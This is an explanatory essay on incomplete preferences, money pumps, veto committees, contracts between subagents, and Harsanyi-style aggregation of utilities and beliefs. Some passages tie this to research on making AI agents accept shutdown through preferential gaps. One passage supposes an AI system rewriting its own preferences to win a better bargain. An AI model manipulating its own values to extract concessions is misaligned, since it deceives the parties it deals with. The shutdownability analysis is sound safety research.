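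But the same table also supports Wentworth. Whichever permitted row the committee picks, some completion of its preferences would pick it too. Someone who cares mostly about pepperoni would pick the first, someone who cares mostly about mushroom would pick the last, and someone who always takes the money would pick the third. Only the forbidden row would show that the committee's preferences are incomplete, because there it gives up fifty cents to get pepperoni and then another fifty cents to get mushroom.

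There is an exception if the completion has to be an expected utility maximizer. Suppose the committee can choose a pepperoni, mushroom or olive pizza, and both members rate olive at 1.4. It may choose olive, because one member rates pepperoni lower and the other rates mushroom lower. But both members would prefer to toss a coin between pepperoni and mushroom, which is worth 1.5 to each on average. A single utility function that respects this preference must put pepperoni or mushroom above olive, so an agent maximizing it would never choose olive. The exception disappears if the committee can toss the coin itself, because the olive pizza is then dominated.

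Petersen and Wentworth were largely answering different questions. Petersen asked which options the agent's preferences permit before it starts, which one must know to predict its choices in a new problem. Wentworth asked what the agent does after it starts, especially whether it will spend resources to move from one side of a gap to the other. He had in mind a proposal to make AI agents accept shutdown by giving them gaps, which would require an agent that won't spend resources to swap in either direction.

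Petersen's rule doesn't guarantee such refusals. The mule may push open a heavy gate to reach the water even when it could have the hay without effort, provided that its preferential gap is wide enough that it still doesn't prefer either option once the effort is counted. Petersen agreed that, for Wentworth's purpose, the agent would have to meet conditions beyond having several permitted options. Thornley also accepted that an agent avoiding a money pump acts as if it had completed its preferences. He thought it was an open question whether an agent that reliably chooses B over A− to avoid the pump would also pay to get B.

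### Can anyone see the difference?

Imagine a second agent that picks one completion at random when it is switched on and keeps it. If both agents foresee all their choices, an observer usually can't tell them apart from a single run. Restarting them doesn't help much, because both may choose differently each time. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025) defines lacking a preference between two options as choosing stochastically between them. By this definition, the randomly completed agent would lack a preference if it were restarted before every choice, but not if it kept running, unless its completion happened to contain a tie.

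They differ when they keep running and meet choices they didn't expect. Thornley described a test for this, using an agent known to prefer A with an extra dollar to A alone. Suppose the agent takes A when offered A or B, then accepts a swap of A for B. It is then offered A and a dollar in exchange for B. If its preferences are complete, its first two choices show that it is indifferent between A and B, so it must accept. An agent with a gap between A and B can refuse, and Petersen's extended rule permits this because the agent has never turned down anything better than B.

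The test works only if the agent believes each offer is the last. An agent with complete preferences that liked B best could have behaved the same way if it had foreseen all three offers, taking A first because it knew it could swap later. So the further ahead an agent can see, the less we can learn from its behaviour about gaps in its preferences.

The test also requires knowing one of the agent's preferences in advance, and testing is harder with only a record of choices. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, found that checking whether choices fit an incomplete preference can be computationally hard and may even require infinite data.

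## Would committee members agree to merge by contract?

A committee whose members each hold a veto may refuse two trades that together could benefit all of them. Suppose someone offers two deals to Alice and Bob, the traders in Wentworth's market. In the first, Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have two extra peppers and Bob would have as many mushrooms as before. Alice could then give Bob one of the peppers, leaving each of them a pepper better off.

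The example comes from a dispute between Wentworth and Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, which Soares later wrote up as a dialogue. Wentworth thought the example showed that a group of agents needn't behave like an agent. Soares replied that competent traders would accept both offers and share the gain.

Soares agreed that the market has no utility function over its total stock of peppers and mushrooms, but thought the outcome should include who holds what. Wentworth answered that the vetoes would still leave the market's preferences incomplete. This is true as long as Alice and Bob vote on one trade at a time, but Soares thought they would complete the preferences by bargaining.

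Alice and Bob's utility functions don't settle the terms of their bargain. The units of each person's utility are arbitrary, so maximizing the sum would give an arbitrary answer. They also need some shared idea of what is fair. One candidate, which doesn't depend on the units, is to give each person a utility halfway between the utilities of their worst and best possible deals.

Soares argued that the members could gain even without side payments. Suppose Alice and Bob know that a coin toss will decide which of two offers they get. One gives Alice a million dollars and costs Bob one dollar, and the other does the reverse. If each has a veto, whoever would lose a dollar will block the offer. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each gains almost half a million dollars on average. But whoever loses the toss will be tempted to use the veto after all, to avoid losing the dollar.

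Wentworth came to accept much of this as an account of what clever traders would do, but not as a description of most existing systems. For example, the pancreas and the thalamus both draw on the body's energy supply, but they can't respond to an argument for trading energy with each other. Soares agreed that many real systems are better at avoiding money pumps than at taking available gains.

### Strong incompleteness

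In *Why Not Subagents*, Wentworth and David Lorell turned Soares's challenge into a general argument. Wentworth there took back the claim, made in *Why Subagents?*, that a system with incomplete preferences needn't follow a dominated strategy. The new committee has two members, David and John, who rate five pizzas:

| Member | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
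| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David ranks anchovy above both toppings and John ranks it below both. So John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, even though the two swaps together would replace mushroom with pepperoni, which both members prefer.

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers B (pepperoni) to A (mushroom) but has no preference between C (anchovy) and either of them. This is nearly the small-improvement test, with B as the improved version of A, so no utility function can represent these preferences. The earlier pizza committee's preferences are only weakly incomplete, because it had just one unranked pair. They become strongly incomplete when someone adds fifty cents to one of the two pizzas.

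If preferences are incomplete but not strongly so, a utility function can represent them. Suppose an agent has no preference between X and Y, or between Y and Z. If it preferred X to Z, its preferences would be strongly incomplete, because it would rank Y against neither of them. So it has no preference between X and Z either. We can therefore sort the options into groups so that the agent has a preference between two options exactly when they are in different groups. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function. An agent that refuses to swap in either direction within a group still fits this function if we suppose it wants a tiny payment for the trouble of swapping.

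A merger can benefit both members only because there is a third pizza. If they chose only between anchovy and pepperoni, anything that helped John would hurt David. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) proves a similar result in a different model, where agents are probability distributions over outcomes and merge by taking weighted averages of their log probabilities. Such a merger can't make every member strictly better off if there are only two outcomes, but can if there are three or more.

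### The randomized contract

John could promise not to veto swaps from mushroom to anchovy if David promised not to veto swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee would then rank all five pizzas, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If it were offered both swaps in the right order, each member would gain a point.

But the offers may not come in pairs. Suppose the committee has a one in four chance of starting with a mushroom pizza and receiving a single offer, to swap it for anchovy. Otherwise it starts with anchovy, and the only offer is to swap it for pepperoni. With either swap, one member loses a point and the other gains two.

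| Contract | Chance of mushroom | Chance of anchovy | Chance of pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John gives up his veto, and David does so with probability 1/3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

David loses if both members give up their vetoes, because he has to give something up three times as often as John does. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the members draw a random number when they sign the contract to decide whether David keeps his veto. With a probability of one third, anchovy is exactly as common as it was under the vetoes. The only change is that in a quarter of cases the committee gets pepperoni, which both members prefer, instead of mushroom.

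Suitable probabilities always exist in this three-way case, by the intermediate value theorem. The committee ends up with anchovy more often if John is more likely to give up his veto, and less often if David is. If John always gives up his veto and David never does, the chance of anchovy rises from 3/4 to 1. If both always give up their vetoes, it falls to 1/4. With John's probability held at one, the chance of anchovy changes continuously with David's probability, so some value of David's probability makes it exactly 3/4. If anchovy had become more common when both gave up their vetoes, the contract would instead have fixed David's probability at one and lowered John's.

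Wentworth and Lorell concluded that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because there is always some contract that all the members would rather sign. Once no such contract remains, a utility function represents the committee's preferences, so the only stable committees are utility maximizers. One reader pointed out that if both offers arrive in order, this particular contract takes the committee all the way from mushroom to pepperoni only a third of the time. But the argument requires only that some contract improves on the vetoes, so this one need not be the best.

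The resulting utility function is weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. It only puts finitely many pizzas in order, and any numbers in the same order would represent that ranking equally well, so it doesn't determine how to choose between lotteries. Suppose the committee's completed ranking is pepperoni, then anchovy, then mushroom. Someone offers the committee a coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom in exchange for an anchovy pizza. John wants to accept because he values the toss at 2.5 and anchovy at 1, but David values them at 1.5 and 3 and wants to refuse.

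The committee therefore has a new gap and needs a new contract. The members could treat each lottery as one more option and repeat the argument, but a ranking of lotteries can still violate independence. Expected utility requires further assumptions, such as those that lead to a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

### Does a foresighted committee need a contract?

Thornley objected that the argument only works for short-sighted agents. If an agent knows that it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, the Caprice Rule already forbids it from keeping the mushroom pizza. If it doesn't know this, it won't notice that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley compared it to someone who didn't buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

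Wentworth answered that an agent can think carefully about the future and still not know which offers it will get. Thornley extended the rule to cover this uncertainty. Suppose that after accepting anchovy, the agent has an even chance of being offered a swap for pepperoni, and would take that offer with probability p. Accepting anchovy then amounts to a lottery that gives pepperoni with probability p/2 and anchovy otherwise. The agent should accept if it prefers this lottery to mushroom, and can accept or decline if it has no preference between them.

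Another participant thought that keeping the mushroom pizza would still be a mistake, because accepting anchovy never leads to anything the agent likes less. This is too strict, because a committee member can have a good reason to refuse. If the chance of a pepperoni offer were only one in three, John could expect at most 1.67 from accepting anchovy, and mushroom is worth 2 to him.

The extended rule also deals with the example in the table. At the start, refusing every swap is worse for both members than the plan in the last row, so a committee that follows the Caprice Rule won't choose it. But if David and John are separate people, carrying out the better plan requires each to sometimes allow a swap he would rather stop, which is a promise, written or unwritten, to give up a veto.

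A real committee would still need an agreement, but Thornley's objection changes what it has to cover. The members could agree to rule out only the plans that are worse for everyone and leave the rest open. They would stop wasting opportunities without having to settle every disagreement in advance, although the plan they picked might look like the choice of a single maximizer.

Thornley conceded that foresight doesn't give an agent a reason to preserve its gaps either. Agents usually have reason to resist changes to their preferences, because the changes would lead them to choose things they now like less. But an agent that fills a gap will only choose things its present preferences already permit. Wentworth noted that in all of Thornley's examples, the agent is indifferent between keeping its gaps and filling them. A committee's gaps are better protected, because filling one in David's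 favour may leave John worse off, and John can object.

### Two pumps that cancel

Thornley doubted that even a short-sighted agent would always benefit from completing its preferences. Suppose the agent has to choose between A and B, which it can't rank, and that A+ and B+ are slightly better versions of them. There are two equally likely scenarios. In one, the agent is later offered A+, but only if it chose B. In the other, it is later offered B+, but only if it chose A. The agent chooses A with probability p.

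The probability that the agent ends up with A when it could have had A+ is 0.5p, and the probability that it ends up with B when it could have had B+ is 0.5(1 − p). The total is 0.5 whatever p is, so committing to A or to B doesn't reduce the risk. If the scenarios instead had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, committing to B would lower the risk to 0.4. The agent would need foresight to lower it further.

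But the members could make a different commitment. Let A be the earlier committee's pepperoni pizza, worth 2 to the pepperoni lover and 1 to the mushroom lover, and let B be its mushroom pizza, worth 1 to the pepperoni lover and 2 to the mushroom lover. Each pizza also has an improved version that comes with fifty cents, worth half a point to each member. If the committee tosses a coin to choose its first pizza and then vetoes every swap, each member gets 1.5 on average. If the members instead agree to accept any swap that comes with fifty cents, the committee will end up with each of the four options a quarter of the time, and each member's average will rise to 1.75.

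This agreement makes the committee treat pepperoni and mushroom as exactly equal. Thornley's calculation leaves out this way of completing the committee's preferences. The example shows that committing to one side of a gap may be useless, but it does not show that the members have nothing to gain from a contract.

### Short-sighted votes and far-sighted contracts

Wentworth and Lorell pointed out that, oddly, the members in their argument ignore the future when they vote on a swap but sign contracts entirely for the sake of the future. One possible explanation is that someone or something else does the planning. A designer might choose the committee's preferences before it starts trading, or evolution or neural network training might favour committees that waste less.

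Thornley replied that this is no longer the coherence argument, in which a capable agent notices its own waste and corrects it. If designers choose the preferences, they can also choose to leave gaps in them. He accepted that training might make this difficult, but that difficulty would come from training rather than coherence.

Alternatively, the members could look ahead when they vote and value a pizza partly for what they might get in exchange for it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a vegetarian will offer them a sausage pizza for a mushroom one. A mushroom pizza is then worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 to David and 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2 to John. Both value it above pepperoni, so they will swap a pepperoni pizza for it. If the vegetarian goes home without making the offer, David and John will want the pepperoni pizza back.

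The members need to agree on a policy that takes account of the time left and any news about who is trading, so a contract that fixed one ranking of the pizzas would work badly for them here. One reader inferred that the members would use the completed ranking only to reach outcomes they jointly prefer. On this view, the committee would act like a utility maximizer at any moment, but it would have no reason to stop its ranking from changing later, and it would keep its original incomplete preferences.

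### Offers that never come

The contract depends on a chain of swaps from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni. In the discussion below *Why Not Subagents*, a reader gave an example in which no such chain is possible. It has three outcomes. In the first, David is dead and John is in prison; in the second, David is dead and John is free; in the third, John is dead and David is alive. As a pair, they prefer the second outcome to the first, but they disagree about whether either is better than the third. Their preferences are strongly incomplete, but a contract like the one about pizzas would have to move them from the first outcome to the third and then to the second, which would require bringing David and then John back to life.

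Another reader replied that this is just a case where certain offers have zero probability. A promise about an offer that never comes has no effect, so David and John are indifferent between signing and not signing. That weakens Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion, though, because members have a reason to close a gap only if they expect offers that would make closing it worthwhile, so other gaps can last indefinitely.

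Irreversible outcomes don't always rule out a useful contract, because the members may be able to sign it early. Suppose David and John are on a desert island, and a boat with one free seat may arrive. Neither will agree to give the other the seat. But if the boat would otherwise leave with the seat empty, both are better off agreeing to toss a coin for it, provided the loser can be trusted to stay behind.

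Members may also disagree about which offers are likely. In the table's example, both thought there was a one in four chance of starting with a mushroom pizza. Suppose instead that David thinks the chance is one in ten and John thinks it is one in two. David expects John's promise to be of little use, so he will give up a veto at most two-ninths as often as John does. John expects to lose a lot by keeping his promise, so he wants David to give up a veto at least half as often as he himself does, and no pair of probabilities satisfies them both.

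Wentworth and Lorell suggested that such members could use bets or insurance instead. David could sell John a ticket for thirty cents that pays a dollar if they start with mushroom. David thinks the ticket is worth ten cents and John thinks it is worth fifty, so they both expect to gain. Bets like this make new contracts possible, but that doesn't show that a group using them acts like an agent with a single set of beliefs.

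### Private information and the cost of contracts

So far the members have known each other's ratings. In practice they might not, and David could exaggerate the loss of an anchovy pizza to get better terms. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that private information can make efficient bargaining impossible. In their model, a seller and a buyer of a single object each know only their own value for it. The two values are independent, and each can lie anywhere in a certain range. If the ranges overlap, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless it forces someone to take part at an expected loss or an outsider subsidizes it.

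Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In a game that Chatterjee and Samuelson had analysed, the seller and buyer name prices at the same time, and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of her value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two thirds of his value plus 1/12. If her value is 0.4 and his is 0.6, she asks for about 0.52 and he offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though trading would give them a combined gain of 0.2.

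They trade only if the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no voluntary procedure without a subsidy achieves a larger total gain on average. To ensure every worthwhile trade, an outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6. The traders miss 7/16 of the worthwhile trades but lose only about 16 percent of the possible gains, because the missed trades are the least valuable.

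John's veto is like the seller's object because he will give it up for the right price, but David doesn't know that price. They may therefore fail to merge even though both would benefit. But the theorem doesn't imply that they must fail. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 leads to a trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The theorem also assumes that both sides are risk-neutral and that an extra dollar is always worth the same to them, and efficient trade is sometimes possible without these assumptions.

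Members who face many similar decisions can do better by linking them. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) proposed giving each person a budget of claims. If everyone knows that David cares strongly about one swap in ten, he may claim to care strongly about only that many, and he will want to save these claims for the swaps where they are true. As the number of independent decisions increases, the inefficiency caused by private information becomes negligible. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, loosened one of the original bounds but confirmed the main theorem. For bargaining between two people, *A note on linked bargaining* describes a more refined procedure in which the inefficiency shrinks exponentially.

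Linking any finite number of decisions can leave some inefficiency, and *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions* shows that linking a finite number of votes never achieves full ex ante efficiency. Linking should work well for traders who meet every day, but much less well for two parties who bargain once about whether to merge permanently.

AI systems might be able to verify each other's preferences. In a proposal that goes back to Tim Freeman, a system proves what code it runs by letting a new system replace it. Both parties monitor the construction of the replacement, and the old system then hands over all its resources and shuts down. Richard Ngo, one of the three researchers who studied mergers of probability distributions, objected that this only helps systems merge if they have explicit utility functions to combine. A neural network usually doesn't have one that anybody can read. A system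 might also change its own preferences to get a better deal. For example, if it gains by saying that it will be furious without more cake, it may rewrite itself to make this true.

Contracts also take time and money to arrange. Wentworth and Lorell suggested that if a market wastes gains because it has no representative agent, a broker could arrange the missing contract and keep a share of the gains. They asked why economists who deny that markets have a representative agent hadn't already gotten rich this way. One reader imagined an entrepreneur asking San Francisco Bay Area residents who keep blocking each other's building projects to each waive some of their vetoes at random. In the pizza example, the broker could charge each member a fee worth up to a quarter of a point. If arranging the contract costs more than that per member, the members are better off keeping their vetoes.

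### Which contract would they choose?

Even if contracts are free and nobody has secrets, the members still have to agree on which one to sign. Suppose John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability q. David's average is 3 − 0.75q, and John's is 1 + 1.5q. Both do better than they would with both vetoes in place if q is between 1/6 and 2/3. David gets the whole gain at 1/6, and John gets it at 2/3.

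Wentworth and Lorell set q at 1/3, which keeps anchovy as common as before. That is convenient for the proof but doesn't make the value fair. The halfway rule that Soares mentioned would set q at 5/12, giving David 2.6875 and John 1.625. Other ideas of fairness would lead to other values of q, and each would produce a different mixture of rankings.

Wentworth and Lorell treated this as an ordinary bargaining problem and accepted that the members could end up with a dominated arrangement if bargaining broke down. This exception is serious because David may hold out for a value near 1/6 and John for one near 2/3, and the vetoes stay in force while they argue.

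The members may also care about how they reach a decision. They might dislike haggling, or object to letting a random number decide whose veto counts. The table's ratings cover only pizzas, so they leave out any such dislike. If it would lower each member's rating of the contract in the last row by more than a quarter of a point, neither will want that contract, and they waste nothing by remaining a committee.

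## What does Harsanyi's theorem imply, and what if members disagree about probabilities?

Even if the members of a committee sign a contract that completes the committee's ranking of outcomes, that ranking may not determine how they should choose between gambles. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if a group maximizes expected utility when choosing between gambles, and never overrides a preference that all its members share, its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs.

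The theorem has three premises. Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The group's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy them too. Finally, the group respects unanimity, so if every member likes X at least as much as Y, the group does as well. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, write the resulting utility function as

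u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ

where u₁ to uₙ are the members' utility functions, the weights θ are zero or positive, and the constant γ makes no difference to any choice. If the group has to respect only unanimous indifference, the formula still holds, but some weights may be negative, so the group might count a member's gain as a loss.

Harsanyi assumed that the group's preferences are complete, so his theorem can't show that a committee must complete its preferences. A veto committee respects unanimity and satisfies independence, yet its preferences are incomplete. The theorem only restricts which expected utility maximizer the committee could become. Even this positive result was unusual, because most theorems about combining people's preferences show that some set of reasonable conditions can't be satisfied together. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerned alternatives that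 everyone could describe with certainty, and Mongin and Pivato (2018) portray Harsanyi, who started from risk, as an exception among the welfare economists of the time.

### Why a weighted sum?

Suppose the group consists of Alice and Bob. Outcome a gives Alice a utility of 1 and Bob 0, outcome b gives Alice 0 and Bob 1, and outcome c gives each of them 0.4. We can plot each outcome as a point, with Alice's utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical. A lottery between two outcomes lies on the straight line between their points, because expected utility is an average. A coin flip between a and b lies at (0.5, 0.5). Lotteries over all three outcomes fill the triangle whose corners are a, b and c.

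The group is indifferent whenever both members are, so its preferences depend only on where a lottery lies on the plot. If it is indifferent between two points, independence makes it indifferent between either point and any lottery over the two, so its indifference curves are straight lines. Independence also makes these lines parallel, and unanimity prevents them from sloping upwards. Parallel lines that slope downwards are the indifference curves of a weighted sum, and their slope gives the ratio of the weights.

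An arrangement is Pareto optimal if no available alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that every such arrangement maximizes some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, even if the group itself has no preferences. The set of attainable expected utilities is convex, so a straight line can touch it at any Pareto optimal point without cutting through it. If Alice and Bob plan all their decisions together and the plan is Pareto optimal, a single pair of weights fits the whole plan. But this doesn't make them prefer that plan to the other Pareto optimal ones. They may still have a preference gap between a and b, so that a small bonus for Bob wouldn't persuade Alice to give up a.

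Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Equal weights satisfy its premises, and so does giving Alice all the weight. In the talk *Partial Utilitarianism*, Danan (2022) points out that the weights can change arbitrarily when the members' preferences change. Philippe Mongin showed in 1994 that the weights stay constant if the group's ranking of any two options depends only on the members' utilities for those two. If the ranking also doesn't depend on which member has which utilities, the weights are equal.

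But equal weights mean little until someone decides how much of Bob's utility counts as much as one unit of Alice's. Relative utilitarianism does this by giving each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and best outcome a utility of 1. Members negotiating a contract, as David and John did over their pizza vetoes, don't have to accept this convention, and those it disadvantages will probably propose a different one.

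### Maximizing a product instead

A group might prefer to maximize the product of its members' expected utilities, as in John Nash's theory of bargaining. Its choices then don't depend on the units used to measure each member's utility, and it avoids leaving any member with nothing.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
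| Coin flip between a and b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

This group prefers the coin flip to c. But once the coin has picked a or b, the product is 0, so the group will switch to c if it still can. Alice and Bob then both end up with 0.4, although each could have expected 0.5 if the group had kept to the coin's result.

A trader can turn this into a money pump. Suppose the group starts with c, and every trade costs each member 0.05. The group pays for the coin flip, because 0.45 × 0.45 is more than 0.16. After the coin lands, the group pays again to return to c, which leaves each member with 0.3. A group that foresees this will refuse the flip and keep 0.4 for each member, but it gives up the 0.45 that each could have expected from paying once and keeping the result.

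The group could instead calculate the product for each outcome separately and then take the average. The coin flip now scores 0 and c scores 0.16, so the group chooses c and never changes its mind. But Alice and Bob both prefer the flip. If the group's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, it can depart from a weighted sum only by violating independence or by overriding its members when they agree.

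A veto committee does better than either version of the product rule. Both members agree to swap c for the coin flip. If the flip yields a, Alice vetoes a return to c, and if it yields b, Bob does. Each therefore has an expected utility of 0.5, the same as in a group that maximized the equally weighted sum of their utilities.

### Fairness

The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967. With equal weights, the group is indifferent between choosing a and flipping a coin between a and b. Diamond thought the flip was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. The mother with one treat and two children also prefers to flip a coin. A group that agrees with her violates independence, because it is indifferent between a and b but prefers a lottery over them to either.

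The product rule supports Diamond, since it scores the flip at 0.25 and a at 0. The group can have both the fair chance and the expected 0.5 each if it is resolute, meaning that it flips the coin and treats the result as final, even though the product rule, applied again after the flip, would recommend c. Gustafsson would object that, after the flip, Bob's chance is in the past. I find resoluteness fairly reasonable here, because a fair procedure isn't worth much if the group repeats the decision whenever somebody loses.

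Another response, which Gustafsson also gave about the mother, is to describe the outcomes more fully. In the blog post *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, Schwarz notes that many alleged counterexamples to expected utility theory count only material goods as outcomes. If losing a fair toss is better for Bob than being passed over, his utility for a might be 0.1 after a toss and 0 otherwise. If the same is true of Alice, the toss gives each of them 0.55 on average, and Harsanyi's sum is highest for the toss. This works only if the members themselves care about fairness. If neither does and the group still prefers the toss, the group has a preference where its members are indifferent, which violates the unanimity premise.

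Harsanyi considered the theorem an argument for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being. Amartya Sen objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities only represent preferences and need not measure well-being, and John Weymark later developed the objection. Suppose Alice and Bob dislike gambling with their well-being, and each one's utility is the square root of their well-being. One option gives Alice a well-being of 100 and Bob none, and another gives each of them 36. The first has the greater total well-being, 100 against 72. But the utilities add up to 10 for the first and 12 for the second, so a group that weights them equally chooses the second. Deriving utilitarianism from the theorem therefore requires a separate argument that these utilities measure well-being. The objection is important for ethics but has very little bearing on exploitation, which depends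 only on what the group chooses.

### When the members have gaps too

Danan and colleagues dropped completeness for both the members and the group. Each has a set of utility functions, and prefers one option to another only if no function in the set ranks it lower. They proved that the group respects unanimity exactly when every function in the group's set is a weighted sum of functions, one from each member's set. The proof needs a technical condition, which can always be met if a finite list of utility functions describes each member.

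The theorem covers the whole range between a veto committee and a single maximizer. The first pizza committee rated pepperoni at 2 and 1 and mushroom at 1 and 2, and a dollar was worth one point to each member. If the group uses every possible pair of weights, it is the original veto committee, which won't swap one pizza for the other without a bonus of at least a dollar. If it uses only equal weights, it is indifferent between the pizzas and will swap for any bonus. If it uses every pair that gives the pepperoni lover between 40 and 60 percent of the total weight, the weighted ratings of the two pizzas differ by at most 0.2, so it will swap only for a bonus of at least 20 cents.

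All of these groups respect unanimity, so this requirement alone doesn't push a committee towards completeness. A group can have more or fewer preference gaps than its members. It can even have complete preferences when none of its members do, by choosing one utility function from each member's set and taking a weighted sum. But the choice of both functions and weights is arbitrary.

Danan later asked whether a group could make such choices by a general rule, which would apply to any members and would rank two options using only the members' utilities for those two. If members can have gaps in their preferences and the group must satisfy completeness, independence and unanimity, any such rule must make the group indifferent between all options. Suppose Alice and Bob each have some utility functions that put X up to five points above Y and others that put Y up to five points above X. Nothing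 in their utilities distinguishes X from Y, so a group that has to rank them must be indifferent. Given independence, a ranking that holds for a wide range of utility functions also holds for any part of that range. So the group must remain indifferent even if Alice's and Bob's ranges shrink until both of them clearly prefer X. The same argument applies to every pair of options.

The group therefore has to give up completeness or independence. If it gives up completeness, it can use a set of weights and rank two options only when every weight gives the same ranking, like the pizza committee above. If it gives up independence, it can judge each option by whichever weights are least favourable to it. Danan also considered a group that uses the first rule where it gives a ranking and the second where it doesn't. With every weight allowed, the second rule compares options by the lower of the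 two members' utilities. This brings back the problem with the coin. Alice and Bob both prefer the flip to c, so the group chooses the flip. If the coin picks a, the first rule can't rank a against c, and under the second the group prefers c, because c's lower utility is 0.4 and a's is 0. A veto committee with the same disagreement would have stayed at a.

### The duel

In Harsanyi's theorem, all members face the same lotteries, so they agree about every probability. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, thought this was too restrictive, because people who want the same things, such as peace and prosperity, often disagree about how to get them. Their main example is a duel between two gentlemen, either of whom can still back down.

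| Result | First duellist | Second duellist | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first wins | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| The second wins | −5 | 1 | −4 |
| No duel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each duellist is 85 percent sure that he will win, so his expected utility from fighting is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10. Both prefer to fight. But the sum of their utilities will be −4 whoever wins, so a group that gives them equal weight should oppose the duel whatever it believes about their chances.

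Weighting the duellists unequally hardly helps. If the group's probability lies between theirs, it will prefer the duel only if it gives one duellist more than 97.6 percent of the weight and more or less adopts his beliefs, which in effect lets him decide for the group.

They agree to duel only because they disagree about both which outcome is better and which is more likely. If they had similar beliefs, they would not both agree to it. Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity" in a 1997 article and argued that a group has no good reason to respect it.

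Betting has the same structure. Suppose Alice and Bob each put $10 on opposite sides of a question, each 85 percent sure of being right, and a broker keeps $1 of the pot. The winner gains $9 and the loser loses $10, so each expects to gain $6.15, even though together they are certain to lose $1. This would be a sure loss if they shared their money, but if each cares only about their own, one of them will end up better off, and neither has accepted a trade that is bad given their own beliefs and preferences.

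### Why no compromise works

Critch and Russell's geometric argument still applies when members disagree about probabilities. Each member calculates an expected utility from their own beliefs, and the attainable pairs of expected utilities still form a convex set. So a Pareto optimal group maximizes a weighted sum of them. Problems arise when we try to describe the group as having a probability and a utility function of its own.

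In the earlier pizza example, the pepperoni lover puts the chance of rain at 80 percent and the mushroom lover puts it at 20. If they have equal weight, the pepperoni lover's rating counts four times as much as the mushroom lover's when it rains, and a quarter as much when it's sunny. But a single utility function has to combine the ratings in the same proportion whatever the weather. That is possible only if the members share their beliefs, their utilities are essentially the same, or one of them has no weight.

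Economists and statisticians have proved several versions of this result. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, looked for a general procedure in which the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and its values only on the members' values. They also assumed that the group adopts any probability on which all the members agree, and that its decisions are always Pareto optimal. Under these conditions, a single member must dictate the group's beliefs.

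In 1989 Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved a theorem that rules out a compromise between two members who differ in both beliefs and values. The theorem does not assume a general procedure for reaching one.

*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1993, final version 1995) extended this to any number of members under Savage's axioms. If the group respects unanimous indifference, both its probabilities and its utilities must be linear combinations of the members'. The group usually can't meet both requirements at once. Mongin called the members' probabilities affinely independent if no member's are a combination of the others' with weights that add up to one, and defined the term the same way for utilities. If either the probabilities or the utilities are affinely independent, some form of dictatorship follows.

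The result is even stronger if the group must also prefer X to Y whenever one member does and no member prefers Y to X. If the members all agree that some outcome is better than another, even a dictatorship then fails, and a group preference can meet the conditions only if the members have identical beliefs or identical utilities. A compromise may exist without affine independence, but two members who disagree about probabilities never have this option, because two different probability functions are always affinely independent.

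### Which agreements should count?

Gilboa and colleagues kept the idea of a group with its own beliefs and utilities but weakened unanimity. Their condition applies only when all members are indifferent between two options and agree on the probability of every result of each, and it then requires the group to be indifferent too. They proved that a group meets this condition exactly when its utility is a linear combination of the members' utilities and its probability is a linear combination of their probabilities.

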